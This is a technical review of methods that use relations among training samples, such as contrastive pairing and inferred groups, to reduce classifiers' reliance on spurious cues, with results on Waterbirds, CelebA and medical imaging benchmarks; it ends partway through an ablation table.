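# Using relations among training samples to reduce a model's reliance on spurious cues: methods and evidence on robustness

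## What is a spurious cue, and why compare training samples with one another?

A classifier learns from labeled examples to assign labels to new inputs, such as "waterbird" to a photograph. A *spurious cue*, or shortcut, is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but whose relationship to the label changes in other settings. A *core feature* is an input feature that keeps the same relationship to the label in every setting of interest. Training data usually contain both, and classifiers often come to rely on the spurious cue. Their accuracy then drops where the cue no longer predicts the label.

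One family of remedies adds a *relational regulariser*, a term in the training objective that compares samples with one another. For example, the term might penalise a model for giving two waterbirds different internal representations when only the scenery behind them differs. The ambitious aim is to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data and provide some protection against deliberate attack, without lowering accuracy on familiar data.

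### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcut learning" for a set of failures that researchers had been studying separately, as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture). One example is a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

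They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new images with that layout but did no better than chance when the positions varied. At least three rules fit the training images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. These rules give the same answers on a test set drawn in the same way as the training set, so researchers need test data drawn differently to detect a shortcut.

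The network also cannot tell from the images that shape was the intended rule. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same point with bird photographs. Someone sorting them by habitat would treat the background as the core feature and the bird as the distraction. A feature is therefore spurious relative to a task, and the information about which features are spurious has to come from somewhere other than the labels.

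### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built what became a standard benchmark for this problem. They cut birds out of the photographs in one collection and pasted them onto scenes from another: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, everything else as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type stand against their usual background. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, list the resulting counts:

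| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

A *group* is all the samples that share both a class and a value of the spurious cue, so Waterbirds has four groups. *Minority examples* are training samples whose cue does not match their label in the usual way. In Waterbirds, these are the 56 waterbirds on land and the 184 landbirds on water, or 240 of the 4,795 training images.

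A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, gets 4,555 training images (95.0%) right and every minority example wrong. *In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on test data with the same mix of groups as the training data, and this rule would score about 95% on it. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group where the model does worst, and the rule would score zero. Real networks fall somewhere between this rule and a perfect classifier. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way, it reached 97.3% in-distribution accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy.

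*Out-of-distribution* (OOD) data come from any distribution other than the training one. In this literature, they are mostly data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. The Waterbirds test set is an example, since half the birds of each type appear on each background. Sagawa and colleagues get an in-distribution figure from it by weighting the four group accuracies by the training proportions. Not every average in the literature uses those weights, and the choice affects the result. In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) fitted a plain classifier to features from CLIP, a large pretrained image encoder. Its accuracy was 97.4% with the training weights and 89.0% on the test set without reweighting. It was only 58.1% on the worst group, so using a strong encoder did not remove the problem.

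Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is a lower bound on accuracy for any test set that mixes the same four groups in different proportions, because accuracy on such a set is a weighted average of the four group accuracies. The bound does not cover other distribution shifts, such as photos of mallards in car parks.

*Adversarial robustness* is accuracy on inputs altered by small perturbations chosen to cause errors. The attacker leaves the gull on its lake but changes the pixel values, perhaps too slightly for a person to notice. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) notes that such changes can reduce a model's accuracy to zero. In principle, a classifier could ignore backgrounds completely and still be easy to fool this way.

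### Why ordinary training picks up the background

Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training samples, each taken separately:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the model's output, and $\ell$ a loss that grows as the output departs from the label. Using either the bird or the background lowers the loss, and nothing in the formula favours the bird. The images that could correct a reliance on the background also have little weight, because the 56 waterbirds on land supply 1.2% of the terms.

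The bird predicts the label even better than the background does, yet the model relies on the background. The usual explanation is that the background is easier to learn and that training picks up easy features first. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a two-layer network. Their inputs are strings of d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ (the XOR function), so neither is informative alone. The third value is the cue, which matches the label in all but a small share of samples. After a number of training steps on the order of log(d) divided by the learning rate, the network is almost always right on samples where the cue matches the label and almost always wrong on the rest.

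The proof follows the weights through two main phases. In the first, the weight on the cue grows exponentially fast. By the second, the network classifies the majority samples with a wide margin, so their loss is small and they barely change the weights further. The core feature stays suppressed, even with roughly as many samples as would be enough to learn XOR without the cue. The theorem requires the minority share to shrink towards zero as d grows. For a constant share, which is closer to Waterbirds, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence, which suggests a milder effect where the network eventually learns XOR too but does not forget the cue.

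Other theoretical work agrees more on which features a network learns first than on which it ends up relying on. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that the network learns the spurious feature faster than the core one early in training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) also finds an early advantage for shortcuts, which it attributes to shortcuts explaining more of the variance in the data. But in its analysis, gradient descent on the whole dataset at once favours shortcuts, while descent on small random batches favours core features. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network was also trained on random batches, yet it ended up relying on the cue. Their batches were very large, which may reconcile the two results.

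Results on Waterbirds are consistent with a network learning a spurious cue early and only partly overcoming it. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training after one pass through the data, the network's test accuracy was 93.8% on average but only 6.7% on its worst group. After 300 passes, worst-group accuracy had risen to 60.0%. By then the network classified every training image correctly, including the minority examples, so the remaining errors were a failure to generalise. A large network can memorise the few samples that lack the shortcut instead of learning the core feature from them, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists among the reasons such networks are especially prone to shortcuts.

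### What a comparison adds

A network that has memorised the 56 exceptions and a network that has learned what waterbirds look like can both reach a training loss of almost zero. Each term of the loss involves only one image, so no term links the mallard on the lake with the mallard in the forest. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, point out that many datasets contain informative groupings of examples, which are lost when the samples are shuffled during training.

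A relational regulariser puts such information back as a second term:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,R$$

The first part is the ordinary average loss. R is a penalty that takes two or more samples to compute, and the number λ sets its strength. With λ = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary training. In the simplest case R runs over a set P of related pairs:

$$R = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} D\big(h(x_i),\,h(x_j)\big)$$

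where $h(x)$ is the *representation* of a sample, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, and D is a distance. Other versions compare whole sets of samples, or push some pairs apart, or compare something other than representations. Teney and colleagues, for example, supervise the direction in which the model's output changes between two nearly identical samples with different labels. The weighting varies as well. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, multiply the relational part by λ and the classification part by 1 − λ, which for λ below 1 is the same trade-off on a different scale.

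A two-coordinate example shows how the pairwise penalty works. Suppose the first coordinate represents the bird's shape and the second represents the background, so a waterbird on water gets (1, 1) and a waterbird on land gets (1, −1). The squared distance between them is 4, all of it due to the second coordinate, so shrinking the network's response to the background lowers the penalty. Mapping every image to the same point would also reduce the penalty to zero, but the classification loss would then be high. Training therefore needs both terms, and a bad choice of the weight λ that balances them can reduce accuracy.

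Two waterbirds that are both on water share the point (1, 1), so their distance is zero and the pair does nothing to reduce reliance on the cue. Most waterbird pairs are like this, since two waterbirds drawn at random from the training set have just under a 10% chance of having different backgrounds. When Zhang and colleagues chose pairs by class alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.3%, against 62.6% for ordinary training. The penalty needs pairs that share a class and differ in the cue. The 56 waterbirds on land form 59,192 such pairs with the 1,057 on water, but these pairs are far from independent evidence because they involve only 56 unusual images. A large network might also reach a low penalty by memorising those 56 images and adjusting their representations one at a time, so experiments are needed to test whether what it learns carries over to new birds.

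Two better-known remedies do not compare training samples with one another. Reweighting still sums the loss over individual samples, but gives rare or misclassified samples more weight. Last-layer retraining keeps the representation from ordinary training and refits only the final layer on held-out data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) attributes the success of this method mainly to a better balance of groups in the held-out data.

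### Latent relations

Sagawa and colleagues knew whether the backgrounds of any two Waterbirds images differed, because they had pasted the backgrounds in. Outside such constructed data, usually nobody has recorded the cue. The relation "same class, different cue" is then *latent*, meaning that it holds between samples but is not annotated, so a method has to infer it. Zhang and colleagues infer it from the predictions of an ordinarily trained classifier, while Nadir and colleagues infer it from a small number of images that an expert has labelled.

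Some relations are already recorded, such as which X-rays in a hospital's records belong to the same patient. A method can combine these with inferred relations. Nadir and colleagues give the greatest weight to pairs that share a patient and a diagnosis but differ in the predicted cue, such as a visible medical device.

Methods that infer relations among training samples can only find relations that are present in the data. Zhang and colleagues assume that every group has at least one training sample. If all waterbirds stood on water, no two waterbirds would differ in background, so no pair of them would be informative. The correlation between background and label could then be perfect and still be spurious. Someone would have to collect, edit or generate the missing images.

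### The datasets that recur

Seven datasets recur. The table lists the task and cue for each, and the average and worst-group accuracy of ordinary training in per cent. The models differ from row to row. For the two medical datasets, Nadir and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the features of a frozen medical image encoder.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious cue | Average | Worst group | Figures from |
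|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Sort handwritten digits into five classes | Colour, matched to the class in 99.5% of training images | 20.1 | 0.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 97.3 | 60.0 | Sagawa and colleagues |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not, in celebrity photographs | Gender: 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training faces | 94.8 | 41.1 | Sagawa and colleagues |
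| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic online comment | Mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion | 92.1 | 58.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MultiNLI, a natural language inference test | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | Negation words such as "never", common in contradictions | 82.5 | 65.7 | Sagawa and colleagues |
| CheXpert | Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) or no finding, in chest X-rays | Tubes and other support devices | 75.9 | 35.6 | Nadir and colleagues |
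| ISIC 2020 | Malignant or benign skin lesion | A ruler in the picture | 98.2 | 0.0 | Nadir and colleagues |

The two zeros have different causes. The Colored MNIST test images have random colours, so a model that uses only colour will be right one time in five, which is almost exactly the observed accuracy. On ISIC, the classifier still ranks lesions fairly well by risk (an area under the ROC curve of 86.3%, where 50% is chance), but malignant lesions are so rare that it seems to classify nearly all lesions as benign. The ruler probably contributes less to that failure than the rarity of malignant lesions does.

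Hill and colleagues note that some labels in Waterbirds are wrong, but they keep the errors, as is standard. Researchers choose settings such as λ on the Waterbirds validation set, which has the same even split of backgrounds as the test set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that real validation data might be as skewed as the training data, which would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier than on the benchmark.

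## Where do the relations come from when nobody has labelled them?

The useful relation is between images that share a class but differ in the spurious cue. The labels already give the class, so most methods begin by guessing the cue for every training image. For example, once every waterbird image has a guessed background, waterbirds with different guessed backgrounds can be paired.

### The predictions of a first model

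Zhang and colleagues use a classifier's reliance on spurious cues to infer those cues when they are unlabelled. In the first stage of their method, Correct-N-Contrast, they train a classifier in the ordinary way and save its prediction for every training image. If the classifier relies on the background, it will label a mallard in a forest "landbird". A prediction of "landbird" can therefore stand in for the label "land background", whichever bird is in the image.

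The second stage picks a reference image, the *anchor*. Its *positives* are images of the same class for which the first model made a different prediction, and its *negatives* are images of another class for which it made the same prediction. For a mallard on a lake, the positives are waterbirds that the first model classified as landbirds, and the negatives are landbirds that it classified as waterbirds, such as a sparrow pasted onto the sea. A contrastive loss then pulls the anchor towards its positives and away from its negatives.

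This depends on the first model making mistakes on its own training data. Zhang and colleagues keep it from memorising the labels by heavily penalising large weights (for Waterbirds and CelebA) or by stopping training early, after five passes through Colored MNIST and two through CivilComments.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) infers groups from a fully trained model by blurring each training image and checking whether the predicted class changes. The blur spans about a tenth of the image's width, enough to destroy fine detail but not colour or coarse structure. Within each class, the images whose prediction changes form one group and the rest form another. Presumably, a background lake survives blurring but the shape of a bird's beak does not, so a prediction that relies on the lake will stay the same. This reasoning would fail for a spurious cue made of fine detail, such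 as the markings on a ruler. The method has no numerical cut-off, though the choice of blur size also affects how the images are split.

### Clusters in the first model's representations

A model's internal representation can retain more about the cue than its predictions do. Zhang and colleagues took the outputs of the first model's last hidden layer, compressed them to two numbers per image, and sorted the images into as many clusters as there are classes. They assigned each cluster to a class, choosing the assignment that agreed best with the labels. On Waterbirds, these assignments matched the backgrounds more closely than the model's predictions did. Zhang and colleagues used clusters for all four of their datasets.

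In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) get the relations from clusters alone. They took a network that predicted hair colour on CelebA with 95% training accuracy and grouped its representations with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. With k = 8, about 97.3% of the faces matched the most common gender in their cluster, and 97.0% matched its most common hair colour. Any clustering would score at least 85% on hair colour, because some 85% of the training faces are not blond, but the minimum for gender is only 58%. The clusters therefore separated the faces very cleanly by gender, even though the network was trained without gender labels.

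The positives for an anchor are then images of its class from other clusters. The negatives are images from its own cluster, whatever their class, so training can push apart two images of blond women in the same cluster. If at least 90% of a cluster belongs to one class, Le and colleagues also treat its few images from other classes as likely minority examples and make sure to include them in the small, class-balanced set used for the comparisons.

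*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, a method that clusters heat maps of the pixels behind each prediction. Its success depended heavily on the settings and the dataset. For simple cues, layers nearer the input often gave clearer clusters than the commonly used second-to-last layer. In some cases SpRAy could not find the pattern, probably because there were too few minority examples to form a cluster.

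### A few labelled images, and existing records

An expert who already knows the cue can replace the first model by labelling a few images. In the Pick-and-Predict step of SpurCon, Nadir and colleagues label ten images from each group, or 40 images when there are two classes and two values of the cue. They pass these through a frozen pretrained encoder and average the representations of the 20 images that share a cue value to get a *prototype* for that value. They then give every other image the cue value whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity to the image's representation.

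The even split between classes matters because a water prototype built mostly from waterbirds would encode webbed feet as well as waves. With ten birds of each type, the differences between the birds largely cancel out. The encoder was never trained on the task's labels, so it can't have memorised them, but its representations must capture the cue. The area under the ROC curve for the inferred cue was 95.4% on Waterbirds and 97.3% for medical devices in CheXpert, but only 80.9% for rulers in ISIC, perhaps because a small ruler has little effect on the representation of a whole photograph.

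Metadata such as patient identity can narrow the comparison further. Hospitals often X-ray a patient before and after a procedure, and the two scans show the same ribcage with and without a tube. This pair isolates the cue much better than scans of two different patients. However, patient identity does not reveal which scan has the tube, so Nadir and colleagues still need the inferred cue. They also need patients with more than one scan.

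On Waterbirds, the method uses the bird's species, read from the image's file path, in place of the patient. Species is more informative than a patient number because it determines the class, so it gives the method extra information about the core feature that Correct-N-Contrast does not have.

### Splitting the data into a tree

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, turn the first model's mistakes into a lasting structure. Their neural classification tree (NCT) has one shared image network and a growing set of output units, called nodes. At the start there is one node per class, and every training image belongs to the node of its class. Training then runs for up to three rounds:

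1. Train the network to assign each image to its node. The first round lasts only one to three passes through the data, long enough to pick up easy features and little else.
2. Split every node in two. Images that the network assigned correctly go to the "easy" child, and the others go to the "hard" child.
3. Merge any hard child with fewer than 20 training images back into its easy sibling.
4. Add output units for the new nodes, each fed by its parent's internal representation, and train again. The new units train alone at first, then the whole network does. An extra loss term keeps the parent nodes accurate.

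An image in node $\ell$ moves to node $2\ell + d$, where $d$ is 0 if the network was right and 1 if it was wrong. Suppose landbirds start in node 0 and waterbirds in node 1. A mallard on a lake, correctly classified, moves to node 2. A mallard in a forest, which the network mistakes for a landbird, moves to node 3. Nodes 2 and 3 then both hold waterbirds, but on mostly different backgrounds, and this is the latent relation. Garg and colleagues use the tree itself as the classifier instead of adding a comparison term. A new image goes to the node with the highest output, and the branch above that node gives the class. The nodes could also supply pairs to a relational regulariser.

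To choose the tree's depth, they group validation images by second-round node and use the lowest accuracy among those nodes as a proxy for worst-group accuracy. If another round lowers this figure by more than sampling error would explain, they stop and keep the best round so far.

Why should the hard nodes hold minority examples? Suppose a share ρ of the images has the usual match between cue and label, and the first-round network departs from the cue on a share ε of images in every group. The network then errs on a share ε of the majority and on a share 1 − ε of the minority. By Bayes' rule, the share of minority examples among its errors is

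$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

For Waterbirds, with ρ = 0.95 and an assumed ε of 0.02, this gives a share of about 72%, compared with 5% in the data as a whole. The share falls to 50% if ε is 0.05, and to 20% if ε stays at 0.02 but only 0.5% of the images are exceptions. An ε of 0.02 looks optimistic. After the first round, worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds test images was 18.6%, so even in the minority groups the network predicted against the background at least that often.

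The measured split is still good. After the second round, 82.2% of landbirds on water were in the hard landbird node, and 74.4% of waterbirds on land were in the hard waterbird node. On CelebA, 73.3% of blond men were in the hard node for blonds. These figures measure how much of a minority group reaches a node, which is different from how pure the node is. About 7.7% of landbirds on land also left their easy node. At the training set's proportions, that would be as many as 269 birds, compared with 151 landbirds on water in the hard node. Garg and colleagues acknowledge the risk that misrouting even a small share of a very large group can leave the minority samples outnumbered in a hard node.

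### Samples where the model relies on the cue

*Shortcut Mitigation via Spurious-Positive Samples* (Le, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2026) looks for images on which the model relies on the cue and may be right for the wrong reason, whereas the methods that use mistakes look for images on which the cue misleads the model. It identifies a small set of these images, finds the neurons in an intermediate layer that matter most for them, and penalises the influence of those neurons. The images are related by a shared dependence on the cue, so they don't need to be paired with images that lack it. The method therefore requires neither annotations nor a balanced held-out set, and some groups can be missing from the training data.

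### How much errors in the guess matter

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST. They gave the second stage the true colours instead of guessed ones, then replaced a growing share of them with random colours. For comparison, they did the same with Just Train Twice, an older method that reweights samples based on the first model's errors. The last column is calculated from the dataset's counts, assuming the random colours are spread evenly over all five.

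| Colours randomised | Worst-group accuracy, Correct-N-Contrast | Worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice | Ordinary images wrongly marked as exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 78.4% | 0 |
| 1% | 76.5% | 70.2% | about 380 |
| 10% | 61.3% | 53.8% | about 3,800 |
| 25% | 53.2% | 43.6% | about 9,600 |

The 27-point fall comes from a very harsh test, in which only about 240 of the 48,000 training images are real exceptions. With a quarter of the colours randomised, false exceptions outnumber real ones by about 40 to one. In that setting the method scores 53.2%, while ordinary training scores zero on the same task. The results also vary a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 7 points in the noisiest setting.

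Some errors in inferring relations should do more harm than others. If a method wrongly treats two red digits of the same class as differing in colour, pulling them together achieves little but does no damage. If it wrongly treats two digits of different classes and different colours as sharing a colour, the loss pushes them apart, and the network can reduce that loss by using colour.

Inferred cue labels lower accuracy much less than the noise test might suggest. Replacing them with true labels raised worst-group accuracy from 88.5% to 90.1% on Waterbirds and from 88.8% to 89.2% on CelebA. The first model had identified the cue with 94.7% accuracy on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA, so mislabelling about one CelebA face in six lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.4 points. The loss may be small because exceptions are less rare in CelebA than in Colored MNIST, and a trained model's errors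 are probably less scattered than random ones.

Pick-and-Predict tolerates mistakes by the expert better than mistakes in the inferred labels, as one would expect when each prototype averages 20 images. On ISIC, Nadir and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell from 65.0% to 58.9% when they corrupted 20% of the expert's labels, and to 54.7% when they corrupted 20% of the inferred labels instead. A simple reweighted classifier reaches 58.6%. With a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the first result is effectively tied with that classifier, though they take it as a sign of robustness because it is still higher. The second result is below the simple classifier's.

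A method can also score well overall and still make many errors where they matter most. Nadir and colleagues count 690 CheXpert training and validation scans with a collapsed lung and no support device. These scans supply the informative pairs for that diagnosis. Pick-and-Predict had a 97.3% area under the curve but put only 307 scans in that group, so it missed more than half of the group even if all 307 belonged there.

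### The circularity problem

Methods that infer the cue from a first model's predictions require that model to have learned the cue, because otherwise its predictions carry no information about the cue. The model must also not have memorised the labels, because then its predictions would only repeat them.

If the first model memorises the Waterbirds training labels, no two images of one class have different predictions, so Correct-N-Contrast has no positives to draw on. Yet the predictions would still match the background on 95.0% of the training images, because the labels do. This makes the 94.7% reported for Waterbirds hard to interpret. If it refers to the training images, which are the ones to be paired, a useless first model would have scored slightly higher. A more useful measure is how many of the 240 minority examples the model picks out, and how many other images it picks out with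 them. Final accuracy differs little between inferred and true labels, which is much better evidence that the inferred labels were good. The 84.0% for CelebA is more informative, since guessing gender from hair colour would be right for only 55% of the training faces, and calling everyone female for 58%.

Memorisation can also leave a model with too few mistakes to learn from. The ordinary model that the 2024 study by Le and colleagues started from had a training accuracy of about 99%, so they had to go back to earlier saved versions of it to run a competing method that uses mistakes. Someone who receives only a finished model cannot do that. Clusters can still work in this case, because representations can stay sorted by the cue after the predictions have come to match the labels, but they do not help if the model never learned the cue.

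Garg and colleagues also test NCT on an undersampled version of MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and the training set has very few eights. An ordinary network still classifies eights well. Worst-group accuracy was already 80.8% after NCT's brief first round, so the network's mistakes were less useful for identifying the eights. NCT finished at 93.7%, no better than the 93.9% from ordinary training. Its stand-in for worst-group accuracy also tracked the true value poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on CelebA. This check is also circular, because the stand-in comes from the same partition it is supposed to check.

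To find a first model that relies on the spurious cue, Zhang and colleagues trained several candidates and chose the one with the largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy on validation images. Measuring that gap requires cue labels for the validation set, which has 1,199 images for Waterbirds and 19,867 for CelebA, so "without group labels" here means without them in the training set. Pick-and-Predict explicitly requires an expert, but it used only 40 labelled images per dataset and inferred the cue for the validation images too. It therefore requires far less labelling for someone starting with an unlabelled dataset and a known cue.

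### Missing groups, several cues and core features

If every waterbird were on water and every landbird on land, the background would match the class perfectly. A first model that relied on the background would still make a few mistakes in practice, perhaps on badly cropped birds, and Correct-N-Contrast would treat those birds as the minority group even though no such group existed. K-means would return its eight clusters anyway. The user could not tell from either result that the relation was absent. NCT's merging rule gives some protection against tiny, meaningless nodes, but it could also erase a real minority of fewer than 20 images.

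A training set that lacks one minority group is less of a problem than one that lacks both. In the version of ISIC used by Le and colleagues (2024), 8,349 of the 17,881 benign lesions have coloured patches next to them, but none of the 2,513 malignant ones do. Pairs of benign lesions that differ in the patch may be enough to weaken the network's response to patches. To test this, the researchers added artificial patches to malignant images. Worst-group accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 34.4% for ordinary training.

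Two predicted classes are too coarse when there are several cues, because they can separate men from women or young from old, but not both. Using more clusters helps. Among the non-blond faces in CelebA, Le and colleagues found separate regions for people with beards and for young people, though the network was trained without labels for either attribute. Pairs drawn from different clusters can then differ in any of these respects. Prototypes can also handle several cues, but an expert has to think of every cue, and the amount of labelling grows quickly. Two classes and three yes-or-no cues give 16 combinations, which requires 160 labelled images at ten per combination.

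The worst case is a cluster that reflects a core feature. Suppose a network sorts skin lesions by whether their borders are irregular, which is a real sign of melanoma. Malignant lesions with smooth and irregular borders would fall into different clusters, and the regulariser would draw them together, training the network to ignore the border. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo show in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* that regularisation against shortcuts can suppress causal features along with spurious ones.

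Clustering alone does not show which cues are genuine, such as a border, and which are spurious, such as a ruler, so a person has to look. Garg and colleagues used heat maps of the pixels that each node relied on. The easy waterbird node responded to the lake and the wake behind the bird, and the hard one to the bird's body. They showed five randomly chosen images per node, which is enough to catch a gross mistake but not a subtle one. An expert who names the cue in advance avoids most of this risk, as long as the labelled images do not also differ in something else that matters.

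## How does drawing same-class samples together weaken a cue?

Once a method has guessed the cue and paired the images, it needs a loss term that acts on the pairs. Most methods use a version of the supervised contrastive loss, which Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) designed in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* to raise ordinary accuracy on benchmarks such as ImageNet. They paired images by class alone, and later methods kept the loss but changed how the pairs are chosen.

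### The supervised contrastive loss

The network scales each representation to length 1, which gives a vector $z$. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposite. Let $P(i)$ be the positives for an anchor $i$, and let $A(i)$ be all the samples it meets in the batch, positives and negatives together. The loss for that anchor is

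$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

The loss falls when the anchor becomes more similar to its positives or less similar to its negatives. It averages over the positives outside the logarithm. When Khosla and colleagues moved that average inside, ImageNet accuracy dropped from 78.7% to 67.4%.

The *temperature* τ, a positive number that divides every similarity before exponentiation, controls how much differences in similarity count. If two negatives have similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the anchor, the first weighs about five times as much as the second in the sum at τ = 0.5, and about 3,000 times as much at τ = 0.1. A low temperature concentrates training on the negatives most similar to the anchor, which are the hardest for the network to separate from it. Khosla and colleagues used 0.1 and found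 that lower values generally worked better, until training became numerically unstable.

With one positive and one negative, the loss reduces to

$$\log\big(1+e^{(s_n-s_p)/\tau}\big)$$

where $s_p$ and $s_n$ are the anchor's similarities to the positive and the negative. Take a mallard on a lake as the anchor, a mallard in a forest as the positive and a sparrow pasted onto the sea as the negative, with τ = 0.5. A network that responds mostly to backgrounds might have similarities of 0.2 with the forest mallard and 0.9 with the sparrow. The exponentials are then $e^{0.4}\approx 1.49$ and $e^{1.8}\approx 6.05$, and the loss is −log(1.49/7.54), or about 1.62. If the network responded mostly to the bird, the two similarities might be the other way round, and the loss would be 0.22. To get from the first value to the second, training has to make the network respond less to the background and more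 to the bird.

### Which pairs push against the cue

All the comparisons in Correct-N-Contrast follow this pattern, with inferred cues in place of known backgrounds. If samples are chosen by class alone, a waterbird on water is compared about nine times in ten with a positive also on water and a negative on land. A network that uses only backgrounds might have similarities of 0.95 and 0.1 in such a comparison, so its loss is already low, at 0.17, and the comparison does not push it to stop relying on the cue.

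The earlier two-coordinate example, with one coordinate for the bird and one for the background, makes the point exact. Let $w$ be the share of the representation's squared length that the background takes up. With the pairs of Correct-N-Contrast, the positive has similarity 1 − 2w and the negative 2w − 1, so the loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{(4w-2)/\tau}\big)$$

At τ = 0.5, this loss is 4.02 for a network that encodes only the background (w = 1), 0.69 for an even split and 0.02 for a network that encodes only the bird. Reducing w always lowers it. In the typical class-only comparison, the positive matches the anchor on both coordinates and the negative differs from it on both. Their similarities to the anchor are 1 and −1 for any w, so the gradient with respect to w is zero. Only the remaining tenth of comparisons, which contain a minority example, push the network to reduce w.

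*Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* (2025) also warns, in general terms, that if a texture or background is common within a class, choosing positives by class alone can teach the network to rely on it. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) provides some theoretical support. It proves that easy features can keep contrastive training from learning class features when the representation has too few dimensions or the data augmentation is imperfect, and concludes that the likely cause is gradient descent's bias toward simple features.

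### Correct-N-Contrast in training

The second stage trains a new network on the contrastive loss and the ordinary classification loss together. For Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues gave the contrastive loss a weight of 0.75 and set τ to 0.1. They compared each anchor with 17 positives and 17 negatives. They then used one of the positives as the anchor, with its own negatives, so that the network also trained on comparisons anchored on a minority sample.

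Several of these details affect the result. Without the exchange of roles, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 85.2% instead of 88.5%, though that figure varied a lot between runs. Training the representation first and the classifier afterwards gave 84.0%. The largest drop, to 82.4%, came from adding a projection network, a few extra layers between the representation and the contrastive loss that researchers discard after training. Khosla and colleagues use one, and in general-purpose learning it helps the layers underneath keep information that the loss would otherwise remove, but here the goal is to remove the cue.

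The table gives the worst-group accuracy, in per cent, reported by Zhang and colleagues. "Best rival" is the best competing method that trains without cue labels. Sagawa and colleagues' method, Group DRO, minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst and requires a cue label for every training sample.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best rival | Correct-N-Contrast | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
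| Colored MNIST | 0.0 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| Waterbirds | 62.6 | 83.8 | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 47.7 | 85.3 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| CivilComments | 58.6 | 69.3 | 68.9 | 69.8 |

The method improves greatly on ordinary training on all four datasets and comes within 1.4 points of Group DRO on each. Its lead over other methods without training labels is less certain. The paper highlights an average lead of 3.6 points over one of these methods, Just Train Twice. Over the best of them on each dataset, the average lead is 2.2 points, and the difference on Colored MNIST is well within the variation between runs. Just Train Twice also scored 83.8% on Waterbirds in this comparison, but 86.7% in its original paper. Using the original score would reduce the lead on Waterbirds from 4.7 points to 1.8.

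### How much the choice of pairs contributes

Zhang and colleagues also relaxed the rules for choosing pairs, one at a time. The figures are worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Positives | Negatives | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class, different inferred cue | Different class, same inferred cue | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Same class, different inferred cue | Any class, same inferred cue | 86.1 | 75.0 |
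| Same class, different inferred cue | Different class, any cue | 82.2 | 79.2 |
| Same class, any cue | Different class, any cue | 62.3 | 61.5 |

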